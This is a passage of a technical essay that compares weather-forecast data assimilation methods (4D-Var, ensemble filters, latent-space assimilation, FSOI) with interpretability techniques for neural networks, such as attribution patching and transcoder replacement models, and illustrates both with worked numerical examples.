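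For the tanh unit at 3, the ratio of output to input is 0.332. For an input change of −3, the ratio therefore gives an output change of −0.995, which is exactly right. For an input change of −1, the ratio gives −0.33 and the ordinary gradient gives −0.01, while the true output change is −0.03. RelP's rule is accurate for patches that bring a value close to zero but can be less accurate than the gradient for others. Like simplified physics in a weather model, the rule fails the tangent linear test but may work better for large changes. Its high correlations come from a single task, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model remained difficult.

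A method that agrees perfectly with activation patching can still miss an important component. Suppose an attention head gives equal weight to two tokens that carry the same information. Lowering one token's score doesn't change the output, because the softmax moves the weight to the other token. Both the gradient and activation patching therefore give zero for each score, although lowering both scores together would change the output. Edin and colleagues found between 65 and 1,200 such cases per input on average, depending on the model and dataset. Their method, GIM, estimates the joint effect by calculating the softmax gradient as if the weights were more evenly spread. On a benchmark of how well selected components reproduce a model's behaviour, GIM averaged 2.13, compared with 1.56 for the best version of integrated gradients and 0.93 for plain gradients. But Zhang and Wang found that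 GIM predicted the effects of single patches worse than plain gradients in 12 of 13 comparisons. The choice of method therefore depends on whether the investigator plans to change one component or several.

### Correcting estimates with a few exact measurements

Activation patching measures the true effect of any chosen component, so researchers can use it to sample the errors of linear estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that many of these errors have the same sign on a single prompt, which a forecaster would call bias. They measured the exact effects of 256 neurons per layer. Some of these were the neurons with the largest estimated effects. The others were a representative sample, and the team used that sample's median error to correct the estimate for every unmeasured neuron.

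In Gemma-2-9B, taking the correction from a representative sample of neurons reduced the average error by 17–26% compared with using the same computing time only on the largest estimates. In Qwen3-32B, the reduction was 14–18%, with about 1% of the neurons measured. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the correction from the neurons with the largest estimates, the error increased in eight of nine settings.

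A component's errors can also recur from prompt to prompt. Corrections learned on earlier prompts reduced the error in average effects by 75–79% on a factual task, but increased it by 52% on the names task in Qwen2.5-7B. The team suspects this increase happened because the training measurements were selected in a way that favoured large estimates. Forecasters run the same risk when they estimate error statistics in well-observed regions and apply them elsewhere.

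### Replacement models and their error terms

Another way to make a network easier to analyse is to build an approximate copy from interpretable parts. A *transcoder* is a network trained to reproduce an MLP's output from its input, using only a few active features at a time. *Circuit Tracing* replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer language model with a *cross-layer transcoder*, whose features can contribute to several layers. The resulting *replacement model* lets researchers trace how features influence each other and the output.

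*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that when transcoder outputs completely replace the original activations, the model's top prediction stays the same on only about half of the prompts in a standard text collection. Researchers therefore build a *local replacement model* for each prompt they study. As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes, they run the original model on the prompt and record its attention weights, its normalization divisors and the difference between each MLP's output and the transcoder's version. They then hold the attention weights and divisors constant and add the differences back as error terms. The local model reproduces every activation on that prompt and lacks much of the original's nonlinearity, so backpropagation can measure one feature's influence on another.

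This exact match is no evidence that the transcoder is good. Even a transcoder that always produced zero would match, because the error terms would then contain the entire MLP output. The local model can become inaccurate when an activation changes, because its error terms stay fixed. Suppose an MLP produces 5 and the transcoder produces 3, so the error term is 2. If a change to an earlier activation raises the MLP's output to 9 and the transcoder's to 4, the local model gives 4 + 2 = 6 instead of 9. Frozen attention can cause a similar problem, because in the original model the change might also make a head attend to a different token.

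Researchers therefore need to make the same change in the original model and compare the results. *DifFRACT* (2026) does this for FLUX.1, an image-generation model, by removing individual features and comparing the effects with the local model's predictions. An experiment within the local model alone would always agree with the predictions, because the predictions come from that model.

The error terms resemble the model errors in weak-constraint 4D-Var. In the version that Bonavita and Laloyaux describe, each time step is xₖ = f(xₖ₋₁) + η, where the correction η stays the same throughout the window. The cost function gains the term

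½(η − ηᵇ)ᵀQ⁻¹(η − ηᵇ)

Here ηᵇ is the previous window's estimate of the correction, and Q is again the model-error covariance. The penalty prevents η from absorbing every mismatch with the observations.

Forecasters have to infer the model error η, and they can easily confuse it with an error in the starting state. Suppose a state stays constant for one step apart from model error, and the observation is 3 higher than predicted. If the starting error and the model error both have a variance of 4 and the observation error has a variance of 1, weak-constraint 4D-Var adds 3 × 4/9, or about 1.33, to the estimate of each, even if only one of them is wrong. ECMWF separates the two by their spatial patterns. It introduced the method in 2009, but the method corrected systematic errors effectively only from 2020, when ECMWF adopted a new covariance matrix Q in which model errors in the stratosphere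 had much larger spatial scales than background errors.

A local replacement model avoids this confusion because researchers know both the MLP's output and the transcoder's. But its error terms have no penalty, which corresponds to an infinite Q, so they can take any value, and they change with every prompt, layer and token. A forecaster can carry η into the next window and see whether it improves the forecast, but an error term calculated for one prompt can't be used to predict anything about the next.

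*Circuit-Diff* (2026) shows how error terms can hide a failing transcoder. Its experiments changed one fact in a language model's weights but kept the transcoder trained on the original model. Two scores measured how much of the traced influence passed through features rather than error terms. On prompts about the changed fact, the stricter score fell by about 0.3 and the more lenient one by about 0.06. Neither changed much on prompts about other facts. The local model still matched the edited one exactly because the error terms made up for what the transcoder no longer captured.

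As a remedy, researchers could follow forecasters' practice by collecting error terms from many prompts, calculating their average and covariance, and using that covariance as Q. An error term unusually large by this standard would be a sign that the transcoder does not suit the prompt, even though the local model matches perfectly. This is an inference from weak-constraint 4D-Var, and researchers could test it on edited models, where they know which fact has changed.

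## Experiments that estimate hidden states where the truth is known

Unlike researchers who edit a model's weights themselves, forecasters have no known truth to check their results against, so they test their methods on simulations. In a *twin experiment*, a simulation supplies both the truth and the observations:

1. Run a model and store its trajectory as the truth.
2. Read off the values that instruments would measure, and add random noise.
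3. Give the assimilation method only these noisy values and a wrong starting state.
4. Compare its estimate with the stored truth, including the variables that no instrument measured.

An *observing system simulation experiment* (OSSE) does the same for a realistic atmosphere and a realistic set of instruments. The truth can come from a *reanalysis*, a reconstruction of past weather that a forecasting centre makes by running one assimilation system over decades of observations.

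Both tests tend to make a method look better than it is. The experimenter chooses the noise, so R can be exactly right, and there is no model error if the same model produces the truth and the forecasts. A method that fails under these conditions will probably fail on real data, but a success needs confirmation.

### Correcting the hidden units of a recurrent network

Penny, Smith and colleagues (2021) come closest to demonstrating case (c), in which a network's hidden state has to follow something in the outside world. In *Integrating Recurrent Neural Networks with Data Assimilation for Scalable Data-Driven State Estimation*, they trained a network to imitate a simulated system, then used observations of the system to correct the network's hidden units.

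Their network is a *reservoir computer*, a simple kind of recurrent network. If s is the list of hidden activations and x is the state of the outside system, one step is

s(t + 1) = l tanh(ρW_res s(t) + σW_in x(t)) + (1 − l)s(t)

x′(t + 1) = W_out s(t + 1)

The matrices W_res and W_in are random and stay fixed. Training finds W_out, the *readout*, by linear regression, and an automatic search sets the numbers l, ρ and σ. To forecast several steps ahead, the network takes its own prediction x′ as the next input.

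Instruments measure only some of the variables in the system's state x, and they don't measure the network's hidden activations s. W_out maps s to a predicted x, and H selects the measured variables, so HW_out serves as the observation operator for s. With measurements y, the innovation is y − HW_out s, and the usual data assimilation formulas then apply to s.

Suppose a network has three hidden units and the measured variable is s₁ + 2s₂. HW_out is then the row (1, 2, 0). If the units' background errors are uncorrelated and all the error variances are 1, K is (⅙, ⅓, 0), so an innovation of 3 changes the first unit by 0.5 and the second by 1, and leaves the third unchanged. The third unit would also change if its error were correlated with the other units' errors. Penny and colleagues estimated these correlations from an ensemble of hidden states, all run through the same network.

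The outside system was Lorenz-96, a standard test model that represents weather around a circle of latitude as a ring of variables:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ₋₁(xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ₋₂) − xᵢ + 8

The ring system is chaotic, and errors grow about as much in one unit of time as weather forecast errors do in five days. In the main test, the ring had six variables, and the method used observations of the first, second and fourth. The networks had 800 or 1,600 hidden units, and the ensemble Kalman filter had ten members. A larger test used observations of 15 of 40 variables and an ensemble of 30 members. It had 20 separate networks, each with 6,000 hidden units and each predicting two neighbouring variables.

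With ten ensemble members, every correction to the 1,600 hidden units is a combination of at most nine patterns. This can be enough because small errors in a chaotic system keep growing in only a few directions and die away in the rest. Penny and colleagues assume that errors grow in as many directions in an accurate network as in the system it models, however many hidden units the network has.

### What worked and what failed

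The simplest way to use observations is *direct insertion*, which feeds them to the network in place of its own predictions. This failed when observations were infrequent. Even with perfect measurements of all six variables every 0.2 time units, or about once a day, the network's output soon had little visible connection to the Lorenz system. Direct insertion worked almost perfectly on the Lorenz equations, because the six variables x are the whole state and inserting them corrects all of it. In the network, one correct input leaves errors in the hidden units, which also depend on earlier inputs.

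The ensemble filter succeeded where direct insertion failed. With three of the six variables observed once a day, the estimate reached the true trajectory within a few updates and stayed close to it. The network-based filter was about as accurate as one that used the true Lorenz equations, except when updates came at every model step. When observations were both noisy and infrequent, the network-based filter was more accurate, which surprised the team. In the 40-variable test, the estimate took about 20 time units to settle, after which the observations also corrected the 25 unobserved variables.

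The filter needed 20% inflation with the networks in the small test and 30% in the large one, compared with 1–5% with the true equations. Penny and colleagues found that their networks underestimated how fast small errors grow at first, but reproduced the correlations between errors fairly well. Inflation was a suitable remedy because it multiplies the covariance by a constant, which corrects the size of the errors without changing their correlations. It would not have helped GraphCast in the experiments by Slivinski and colleagues, because that network had lost the correlations.

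4D-Var performed well when observations were frequent and accurate, but it got worse faster than the ensemble filter as they became sparser and noisier. The same slow initial error growth affects the tangent linear model and its adjoint, and 4D-Var had no inflation to compensate. Its strong-constraint form also treated the network as a perfect model. Its B was fixed and diagonal, so it lacked the correlations that the ensemble supplied. In the standard set-up, B gave every hidden unit an error standard deviation of 0.5, although the units can only vary between −1 and 1. A weak-constraint version with a better B might do much better, so the result doesn't show that ensemble filters are generally better for hidden states.

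### Whether the hidden state itself was right

Penny and colleagues measured errors in the Lorenz variables, not in the hidden units. The readout turns 1,600 activations into six numbers, so at any one moment at least 1,594 directions of the hidden state have no effect on the score. Many different hidden states could therefore produce the same accurate estimate. The experiment shows that assimilation can make a network's hidden state useful for forecasting, but not that it recovered a unique hidden state.

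There is some reason to think it came close. In the 1,600-unit network, l is about 0.7 and ρ about 0.1. These settings imply that if two copies of the network receive the same inputs, the difference between their hidden states shrinks to roughly 37% or less of its previous size at each step, so less than a ten-thousandth remains after ten steps. An estimate that follows the Lorenz variables closely should therefore pull the hidden units towards the values the true trajectory would have produced.

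This is an inference from the published settings, but researchers could easily test it by feeding the true trajectory to one copy of the network, recording its hidden units, and scoring the estimated units against them. The argument would be weaker for a network with a long memory, where an error in the hidden units could persist without affecting the current output.

### Assimilation in the code of an autoencoder

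In the reservoir experiments, the hidden state was larger than the system it represented. An autoencoder can make it smaller. Its encoder E compresses a state x into a shorter list of numbers z, called a code, and its decoder D turns the code back into a state. Fan, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *Physically Consistent Global Atmospheric Data Assimilation with Machine Learning*, compressed global weather maps of 69 variables from about 2.3 million numbers to 141,000. They trained the autoencoder on ERA5, the reanalysis from ECMWF, and then searched for the code that minimizes

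J(z) = ½(z − zᵇ)ᵀB_z⁻¹(z − zᵇ) + ½(y − H(D(z)))ᵀR⁻¹(y − H(D(z)))

This is the 3D-Var cost function with D applied before H, as the readout was in the recurrent network. B_z is the covariance of the background errors in the code.

Fan and colleagues estimated B_z from 1,460 pairs of 48-hour and 24-hour forecasts, using the NMC method. It was almost diagonal, so they kept only the variances. The decoder still produces correlations between the weather variables. Suppose a code has two numbers with uncorrelated errors, each with variance 1. Raising the first by 1 adds 2 to the pressure and 1 to the wind, and raising the second by 1 adds √3 to the wind alone. The pressure error then has a variance of 2² = 4, the wind error has a variance of 1 + 3 = 4, and their covariance is 2 × 1 = 2. This gives the matrix with rows (4, 2) and (2, 4) from the first worked example. The decoder's derivative serves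 as the matrix U that forecasters otherwise have to build from known physics.

The best code gives the best weather map only if the decoder is close to linear over the range of likely corrections. To check this, the team added the same change to the codes of different days and compared the effects on the decoded maps. The effects were similar from day to day and roughly proportional to the size of the change. The near-diagonal B_z is also an empirical finding, and Fan and colleagues stress that training an autoencoder does not guarantee it. *Learning more physically realistic dynamics in machine-learning based weather forecasting* (2025) makes a similar diagonal approximation and requires the autoencoder to reconstruct its input with almost no loss. It notes that the approximation holds only locally.

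Researchers can also train an autoencoder so that its code changes linearly over time. *Latent Autoencoder Ensemble Kalman Filter for Nonlinear Data assimilation* (2026) trains the autoencoder together with a matrix that advances the code from one time step to the next, so that an ensemble filter can work with stable linear dynamics.

### Tests with a single observation

Assimilating one invented observation shows which correlations a system contains. Fan and colleagues raised the 500-hectopascal surface by about 50 metres at one point in China and, separately, at one point in Australia. The correction faded with distance. It also came with a wind that circled the high pressure in opposite directions in the two hemispheres, as the Earth's rotation requires, although nobody had programmed this balance into the diagonal B_z.

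Melinc, Perkan and Zaplotnik (2025), in *A Unified Neural Background-Error Covariance Model*, extended the test to the tropics, where the Earth's rotation has little effect on the wind and the balance rules in operational systems do not apply. Their autoencoder compresses about 1.3 million numbers to 12,100, and the diagonal entries of its B_z are typically about 100 times as large as the others. They assimilated an observation of extra water vapour over the equatorial Atlantic. The correction made winds converge near the surface and spread apart at about 12 kilometres, which is how the tropical atmosphere responds to heat from condensing vapour. They write that no other variational system has yet demonstrated this.

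Melinc and colleagues also assimilated the same height observation over Slovenia on two different days. On the day with more north–south wind, the correction stretched further from north to south. An exactly linear decoder would turn a fixed B_z into the same B every day, so it could not produce this difference. The decoder therefore needs some nonlinearity for the correlations to vary with the weather, but it must stay close enough to linear for the update to be nearly optimal.

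When they calculated B_z from ECMWF's operational ensemble of 50 analyses, the diagonal entries were only about ten times as large as the off-diagonal ones. Chance correlations in such a small ensemble may explain this. A code can represent only errors that the decoder can reproduce, and the autoencoder smoothed away much of the ensemble's spread in wind and humidity, where small-scale detail matters most.

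These tests show that the corrections look physically reasonable, but not whether an analysis is accurate. Measuring accuracy requires many observations and a known truth.

### Trials with known truth

The clearest measurement comes from a twin experiment on turbulence in *Latent-space variational data assimilation in two-dimensional turbulence* (Cleary, Wang and Zaki, 2025). They simulated a two-dimensional fluid on a grid of 16,384 points, or 262,144 for the most turbulent case, and measured it at only 64 of them. They then minimized the misfit to a series of these measurements by adjusting either every grid value of the starting state or a code of 1,024 numbers representing it. Both methods ran the full fluid equations forward from the starting state.

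The table gives the average error at the end of the window, as a percentage of the size of the true field. The Reynolds number measures how turbulent the flow is.

| Reynolds number | Grid, interpolated first guess | Grid, first guess from a network | Code, first guess from a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2.5% | 0.4% | 0.06% |
| 100 | 15.0% | 1.6% | 0.28% |
| 400 | 51.6% | 7.5% | 1.7% |

Using the code cut the error by a factor of 30 to 54 compared with the standard method. Much of that gain came from the better first guess, and the code itself accounts for a factor of about four to seven.

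Cleary and colleagues trace the code's advantage to the shape of the corrections. The adjoint receives an impulse at each measured point, so a correction on the grid contains sharp spikes that real turbulence lacks. The decoder, trained on realistic flows, turns the same information into a smooth correction. The measurements still leave many directions of the grid state unobserved, but the code excludes most of them because they would lead to unrealistic flows. The earlier example with only three possible states worked the same way.

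Fan and colleagues ran OSSEs of the global atmosphere throughout 2017, using the ERA5 reanalysis as the truth. They sampled ERA5 at the positions of real weather stations and balloons and added noise with 1% of each variable's natural variance. Both 3D-Var and 4D-Var gave better analyses and better ten-day forecasts when run in the code than on the grid. The set-up favoured the code to some extent, because the decoder had been trained on ERA5. The forecast model, a network called FengWu, was also trained on ERA5.

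### The same methods with real observations

Fan and colleagues then assimilated real data from about 3,000 surface stations and 400 balloons every 12 hours, and withheld 300 surface and 16 balloon observations as a check. At the withheld points, the errors of the 4D-Var analysis in the code were only slightly larger than those of ERA5. Averaged over all heights, the gap was 17 m²/s² in geopotential, equivalent to about 1.7 metres of height, and 0.09 K in temperature. ERA5 had a considerable advantage because it had used far more data, including the withheld observations. But the new method also had help from ERA5, because the team discarded observations that differed too much from ERA5 and the background. ERA5 would not be available for this check in real-time forecasting.

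In the real-data trial, unlike in the OSSEs, the forecast error for some variables rose quickly in the first few steps even though the analysis was accurate. The team suspects this happened because analyses of real observations differ from the ERA5 states on which FengWu was trained. If so, a hidden state can match the observations and still differ from the network's training data.

A later method, HLOBA, removes the iterative search. Fan, Nathaniel and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate and Efficient Hybrid-Ensemble Atmospheric Data Assimilation in Latent Space*, trained a second network to turn the observations directly into a code zᵒ. The update then treats each number in the code separately:

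zᵢᵃ = zᵢᵇ + [Bᵢ/(Bᵢ + Rᵢ)](zᵢᵒ − zᵢᵇ)

Here Bᵢ and Rᵢ are the error variances of the two codes. This is the one-variable update from the first worked example, repeated 141,000 times. The table shows how HLOBA's errors differed from those of two 4D-Var systems over a year of trials. Negative numbers mean HLOBA was more accurate.

| Comparison | Simulated data: analysis | Simulated data: 5-day forecast | Real data: analysis | Real data: 5-day forecast |
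|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4D-Var on the grid | −15.9% | −9.2% | −14.9% | −0.5% |
| 4D-Var in the code | about +5% | about +5% | −9% | +4.2% |

HLOBA needed about 3% of the computing time and 20% of the memory of 4D-Var in the code. When checked against withheld real observations, it was more accurate than ERA5 for 34 of 69 variables. ERA5 was clearly better for temperatures high in the atmosphere, where it benefits from satellite data that HLOBA did not use. With real data, HLOBA produced better analyses than 4D-Var in the code but worse forecasts. According to the HLOBA paper, the method's analyses may follow the observations too closely and be somewhat out of balance as a result.

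HLOBA also estimates its own errors. In the simulated trials, the correlation between estimated and actual errors was 0.42 for single analyses and 0.94 for monthly averages. The estimates are therefore better at showing where and in which season the method tends to be wrong than at showing whether a particular analysis is wrong. They also depend on zᵒ and zᵇ having unrelated errors, but the observation encoder and the forecast model both learned from ERA5 and may share some of its errors.

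### Learning the correction itself

The autoencoder makes B simpler, but someone still has to estimate its variances. Bocquet, Farchi and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate deep learning-based filtering for chaotic dynamics by identifying instabilities*, trained a network to perform the whole analysis step without any B. It receives the forecast xᶠ and the innovations, weighted by R⁻¹ and mapped back to the model's variables, and outputs the correction:

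xᵃ = xᶠ + a(xᶠ, HᵀR⁻¹(y − Hxᶠ))

They trained the network by running many simulated forecast cycles in which it made every correction, and adjusting its weights to bring the analyses closer to the known truth. They did not train it on the output of any existing assimilation method.

The test used the Lorenz-96 model with 40 variables. Measurements covered all the variables every 0.05 time units, equivalent to about six hours, and had noise with a standard deviation of 1.

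| Method | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|
| 3D-Var with a fixed B | 0.40 |
| Learned correction that sees only the innovations | 0.38 |
| Learned correction that also sees one forecast | 0.19–0.20 |
| Ensemble Kalman filter, 20 members | 0.191 |
| Ensemble Kalman filter, 40 members | 0.179 |

A learned correction using a single forecast matched a well-tuned ensemble of 20. This is surprising because the ensemble's spread normally shows which errors are large on a particular day. The correction lost its advantage without the forecast as an input, so the forecast state itself must contain that information.

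To find out what the network had learned, Bocquet and colleagues held the forecast fixed, varied the innovations, and fitted a matrix to the resulting corrections. This matrix, which is the analysis-error covariance in the Kalman formula, was close to the one from a 40-member ensemble, especially in the ten directions with the largest errors. The network behaved as if it calculated a new forecast-error covariance, B, from every forecast, although it had no explicit B.

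This is possible because the current state of a chaotic system largely determines which small errors have been growing. Bocquet, Finn and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the performance of data assimilation neural networks for chaotic dynamics*, point to a method by Sakov that uses no neural network. It traces a single forecast backward in time, then runs the tangent linear model forward along the same path to see which perturbations grow. The resulting covariance is good enough for a competitive filter. The learned correction seems to rely on local patterns that indicate which errors have been growing. A network trained on a ring of 40 variables worked equally well on rings of 20 to 160, which it could not have done by memorizing whole states.

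The 2026 experiments also made the problem more nonlinear by leaving more time between observations. A version of the network that could only multiply the innovations by a matrix matched the ensemble filter at intervals of 0.05 but performed worse than it at longer ones. The unrestricted network, with longer training, performed about as well as an iterative ensemble Kalman filter, which relinearizes the problem several times in each update. It therefore learned more than a covariance; it also learned to respond more than proportionally to large innovations.

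### Whether anyone needs to build a covariance by hand

These results suggest that hand-built covariances are unnecessary when there are many examples with known truth. Bocquet and colleagues used about 262,000 simulated trajectories, and their forecast model was exact. The learned correction also depends on the observations in its training data. It stayed stable when they changed the noise or the number of instruments, but was less accurate than a tuned ensemble filter in some of these tests. It gives a single best estimate, and the 2026 paper says that ensembles remain essential for measuring uncertainty.

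HLOBA's results also suggest that an elaborate B adds little when the code is good. Updating the background variances with a small ensemble reduced its errors by less than 1%, while updating the variances of the encoded observations reduced the analysis error by up to 11.4%. However, the ensemble consisted of older forecasts for the same moment and estimated the background error poorly, so a better ensemble might have helped more.

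*Benchmarking Generative Models for Near-Surface Data Assimilation on Real Station Observations* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared several approaches on data from 11,849 US weather stations. The 3D-Var used a very simple B, which smooths corrections in space and has no correlations between variables. Starting from ERA5, it reduced the error at withheld stations by 33.3%. The best generative model, which learned typical weather maps from ERA5 and used no background or B, reduced it by 35.7%. With fewer stations, the generative model's lead grew from 2.4 to 7.9 percentage points, as one would expect if prior knowledge matters most where data are scarce.

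Huang and colleagues also tested whether an autoencoder has to combine different weather variables in its code, as the explanation for the diagonal B_z implies. Combining them brought no measurable benefit. This may be because the stations in the test observed all four variables, so there was less need to use one variable to correct another. Even so, the result suggests that a diagonal B_z may not be the reason these methods work.

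A learned correction looks more practical for a neural network's hidden state than for the atmosphere, because anyone with the weights can record as many true hidden states as they like. For the reservoir computer, researchers could simulate the Lorenz system, record the hidden values that the true trajectory produces, and train a second network to use noisy observations to correct wrong hidden values. For a language model, they could take the partly concealed prompts suggested for estimating B and train the second network to use the model's outputs to correct a first guess of the activations. Both proposals are inferences from Bocquet's experiments. The second has the limit described earlier that if the outputs contain little information about an activation, the trained network can only return a typical value.

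### Smooth fields and language-model activations

There are several reasons to expect an autoencoder to simplify the covariance of language-model activations less than it did for weather, though the comparison below is an inference.

Weather fields are smooth, in that the temperature at one grid point is usually close to that of its neighbours. A code can therefore be 16 or even 100 times shorter than the map and still reproduce the main features. The turbulence experiment gained accuracy because the decoder replaced spiky corrections with smooth ones. Neighbouring coordinates of an activation vector are not related in this way, so a decoder cannot infer one from the next, and a correction that looks irregular may be realistic.

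Small reconstruction errors may also do more damage in a language model than in a weather model. When a weather autoencoder loses fine detail in the wind, the large-scale pattern survives. In a language model, Xu found that a component of the final vector that barely changes the scores can still change the prediction. Squared error doesn't measure a component's effect on the prediction, so an autoencoder trained to minimize it may discard information that the later layers need. The sparse autoencoder that Luo and colleagues used for comparison noticeably raised the language model's prediction loss, but its design favours interpretable codes over accurate ones, and an autoencoder built only for accuracy might do better.

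Corrections to a weather forecast are small because the forecast is normally close to the truth, so the decoder only has to be linear over a small range. A first guess of activations may rest on the wrong hidden prompt, and replacing that prompt with another can make the activations jump a long way. The errors may then form separate clusters, as in the example of English and French texts. By contrast, Melinc and colleagues found that their weather codes were close to Gaussian, with an average skewness of 0.12 and kurtosis of 0.19.

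Researchers could test all of this on a language model whose weights they have. They would train an autoencoder on one layer's activations, make first guesses from partly concealed prompts, and encode both the guesses and the exact activations. The differences between the two sets of codes would show whether B_z is nearly diagonal and whether the errors are Gaussian. Adding the same change to the codes of many different texts, as Fan's team did with different days, would show whether the decoder is close to linear. Putting the decoded activations back into the model would show how much the compression degrades the model's output.

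## Forecasters' sensitivity diagnostics applied to trained weather networks

The experiments above combined a forecast model with a separate correction step. GraphDOP, a network developed at ECMWF, learns both from data. It uses the observations from one 12-hour window to predict those in the next. It was trained on past observations alone, without reanalysis data or a physical model, so nobody specified what its internal state should contain. To find out what it had learned, ECMWF's scientists used diagnostics that forecasters had developed for physical models. Other groups have checked whether the derivatives used in such diagnostics are correct.

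### What GraphDOP computes

GraphDOP's *encoders* turn the observations from a time window into one internal, or latent, state. Its *processor* advances this state through time, and its *decoders* turn it into predicted observations. In slides for an ECMWF workshop, Boucher compares these three parts to learned versions of a data assimilation function, a forecast model and observation operators.

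The latent state covers the globe with 40,320 points about 110 kilometres apart, each with 1,024 features, for a total of about 41 million numbers. Each observation enters at its nearest point, and each prediction draws on the three points nearest to it. In every layer of the processor, points exchange information only within a limited range. A decoder needs only a place, a time and a few details such as altitude or viewing angle, so it can predict what a weather station would report where none exists.

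In *AI-DOP*, Boucher, Alexe and colleagues compared GraphDOP with ECMWF's physical model at the same resolution for June 2022. In the northern hemisphere outside the tropics, GraphDOP's forecasts of temperature near the ground started with an error of 1.8 K, compared with 2.4 K for the physical model. Higher up, the two were about equally accurate for the first 24 to 36 hours, after which the physical model was better.

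### From a forecast error back to the observations

*Forecast sensitivity-based observation impact*, or FSOI, estimates how much each observation raised or lowered the error of a later forecast. It starts from a squared error:

e(x) = (f(x) − r)ᵀC(f(x) − r)

Here f(x) is the forecast that starts from x, and r is the reference state, the best available estimate of what happened. The symmetric matrix C weights the forecast quantities and can select one variable or one region.

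We want the change in e when the forecast starts from the analysis xᵃ instead of the background xᵇ. Suppose first that the model is linear, so that f(x) = Mx, and call the two forecast errors εᵃ and εᵇ. A difference of two squares is the difference of the two numbers times their sum, and the same holds here:

e(xᵃ) − e(xᵇ) = (εᵃ − εᵇ)ᵀC(εᵃ + εᵇ)

The reference cancels in εᵃ − εᵇ, which leaves M(xᵃ − xᵇ). Moving M to the other side of the product turns it into the adjoint, Mᵀ. A nonlinear model has a different adjoint at each of the two states, which gives the general formula:

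e(xᵃ) − e(xᵇ) ≈ (xᵃ − xᵇ)ᵀ[MᵇᵀC(f(xᵇ) − r) + MᵃᵀC(f(xᵃ) − r)]

Suppose a model with one variable doubles its input, so M = 2. The background is 1, the analysis is 1.4 and the reference value for the forecast is 3. The forecast from the background is 2, with a squared error of 1. The forecast from the analysis is 2.8, with a squared error of 0.04. The squared error therefore changes by −0.96, and the negative sign means that the observations helped. The formula gives the same result, 0.4 × [2 × (−1) + 2 × (−0.2)] = 0.4 × (−2.4) = −0.96. An estimate from the gradient at the background alone, as in attribution patching, would be −1.6.

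The product is a sum with one term for each entry of x, so it divides the total among the entries. In a conventional system those entries are model variables, so forecasters replace xᵃ − xᵇ with K(y − Hxᵇ) to divide the total among the observations instead. *Using Data Assimilation Tools to Dissect GraphDOP* (Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues, 2025) skips this step because GraphDOP's inputs are already observations. It takes xᵃ to be the current window's observations and xᵇ to be GraphDOP's forecast of them from the previous window. An observation's impact is then its innovation multiplied by the corresponding entry of the bracket.

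FSOI divides up the change in forecast error that all the observations produced together, and only an experiment that withholds an instrument shows what happens without it. Suppose two observations produced the analysis of 1.4, one by raising the background by 0.6 and the other by lowering it by 0.2. Their impacts are 0.6 × (−2.4) = −1.44 and −0.2 × (−2.4) = +0.48, so the second one looks harmful. But if we leave it out and keep the first correction, the analysis is 1.6 and the forecast is 3.2, and the squared error is still 0.04.

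A system without an adjoint can use an ensemble to estimate the same quantity. *Preemptive Ensemble Forecast Sensitivity to Observations* (2026) describes this method and explains that the localization area has to move as the forecast runs, because the wind carries an observation's influence along.

### What the derivatives showed

Laloyaux and colleagues trained a reduced version of GraphDOP on a selection of instruments so the diagnostics would fit on one GPU. They first looked at plain sensitivities, the derivatives of one forecast value with respect to every input.

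In one test, the team tracked how the sensitivities changed during training. They calculated how the network's 12-hour temperature forecast for a weather station on Kerguelen, a remote island in the southern Indian Ocean, depended on a satellite's microwave measurements of the lower atmosphere. The sensitivities were small after 1,500 training steps, but after 50,000 they formed a clear pattern, with the largest values west of the island. The island's next weather comes from that direction because the prevailing wind blows from the west.

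A second test examined a storm that reached Ireland on 8 November 2022. The team computed how forecasts of Irish surface pressure for that day depended on water vapour measurements. In the 24-hour forecast, the sensitive area lay slightly west of Ireland, where the storm was at the time. In the 48-hour and 72-hour forecasts, it lay further west, around the low-pressure systems of those earlier days. The result resembles the way 4D-Var infers wind from moving moisture, but Laloyaux and colleagues call their account of the mechanism speculative.

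They then averaged FSOI over January and February 2023. Most kinds of observation reduced the 12-hour forecast error, but channels 4 and 17 of the microwave instrument ATMS increased it. Both channels receive a mixture of radiation from the ground and the atmosphere, which may be hard for the network to separate. By the reasoning in the two-observation example, the increase is a reason to suspect these channels, but the team had not yet tried removing them.

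Some patterns matched what forecasters know from 4D-Var. Pressure readings from remote places such as the oceans had more impact than readings from Europe or the United States, which have many other readings nearby. Satellite data from the end of the input window had more impact than earlier data.

The team also chose C to select one variable at one height, so that they could see what each kind of forecast depended on. They scored these forecasts against *radiosondes*, the instruments that weather balloons carry. At 12 hours, a forecast of a variable such as temperature at a given height depended mainly on earlier radiosonde readings of the same variable at the same height. At 36 hours, microwave data from satellites mattered more. The change was larger around the coast of Antarctica. For temperature about 1.5 kilometres up, radiosonde readings of that temperature contributed 3% of the error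 reduction at one day, and one infrared satellite channel contributed 2%. At four days, the radiosonde readings contributed 0.5% and the satellite channel 3%.

This shift makes physical sense, because air that reaches a station after several days comes from far away, where only satellites have measured it. However, the choice of reference may exaggerate the radiosondes' importance in short-range forecasts. If a station's instrument always reads slightly high, its earlier readings help predict its later ones, even if they provide no useful information about the atmosphere.

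Model bias also distorts FSOI. GraphDOP's forecasts over northern Canada were a few tenths of a degree too cold, and observations there tended to get harmful scores if they were colder than the background and helpful scores if they were warmer. Suppose the true temperature stays at 10 degrees while the model wrongly cools everything by 0.5. The background is 10.5, so its forecast is 10, which is correct. A perfect observation of 10 lowers the analysis to 10 and the forecast to 9.5. Its FSOI is +0.25, a harmful score for an observation with no error. Laloyaux and colleagues suggest that FSOI could eventually be used to clean training sets, but anyone doing so would first have to correct for this effect, or they would remove good data and keep the bias.

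### Tests of the internal state

All of these derivatives connect inputs to outputs. Laloyaux and colleagues infer that GraphDOP builds a coherent internal representation of the Earth system, but very different internal states can produce the same derivatives. If an encoder multiplies a measurement by 2 and a decoder multiplies the result by 3, the derivative from input to output is 6. It is also 6 if the encoder multiplies by 6 and the decoder by 1. With 1,024 features at every point, there are infinitely many ways to rearrange the internal state without changing the derivatives.

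In *Learning from Nature*, Lean, Alexe and colleagues (2025) tested the latent state more directly. They reasoned that if the state contains one shared description of the weather, decoders for different instruments should produce consistent outputs, even where one of those instruments has never provided observations.

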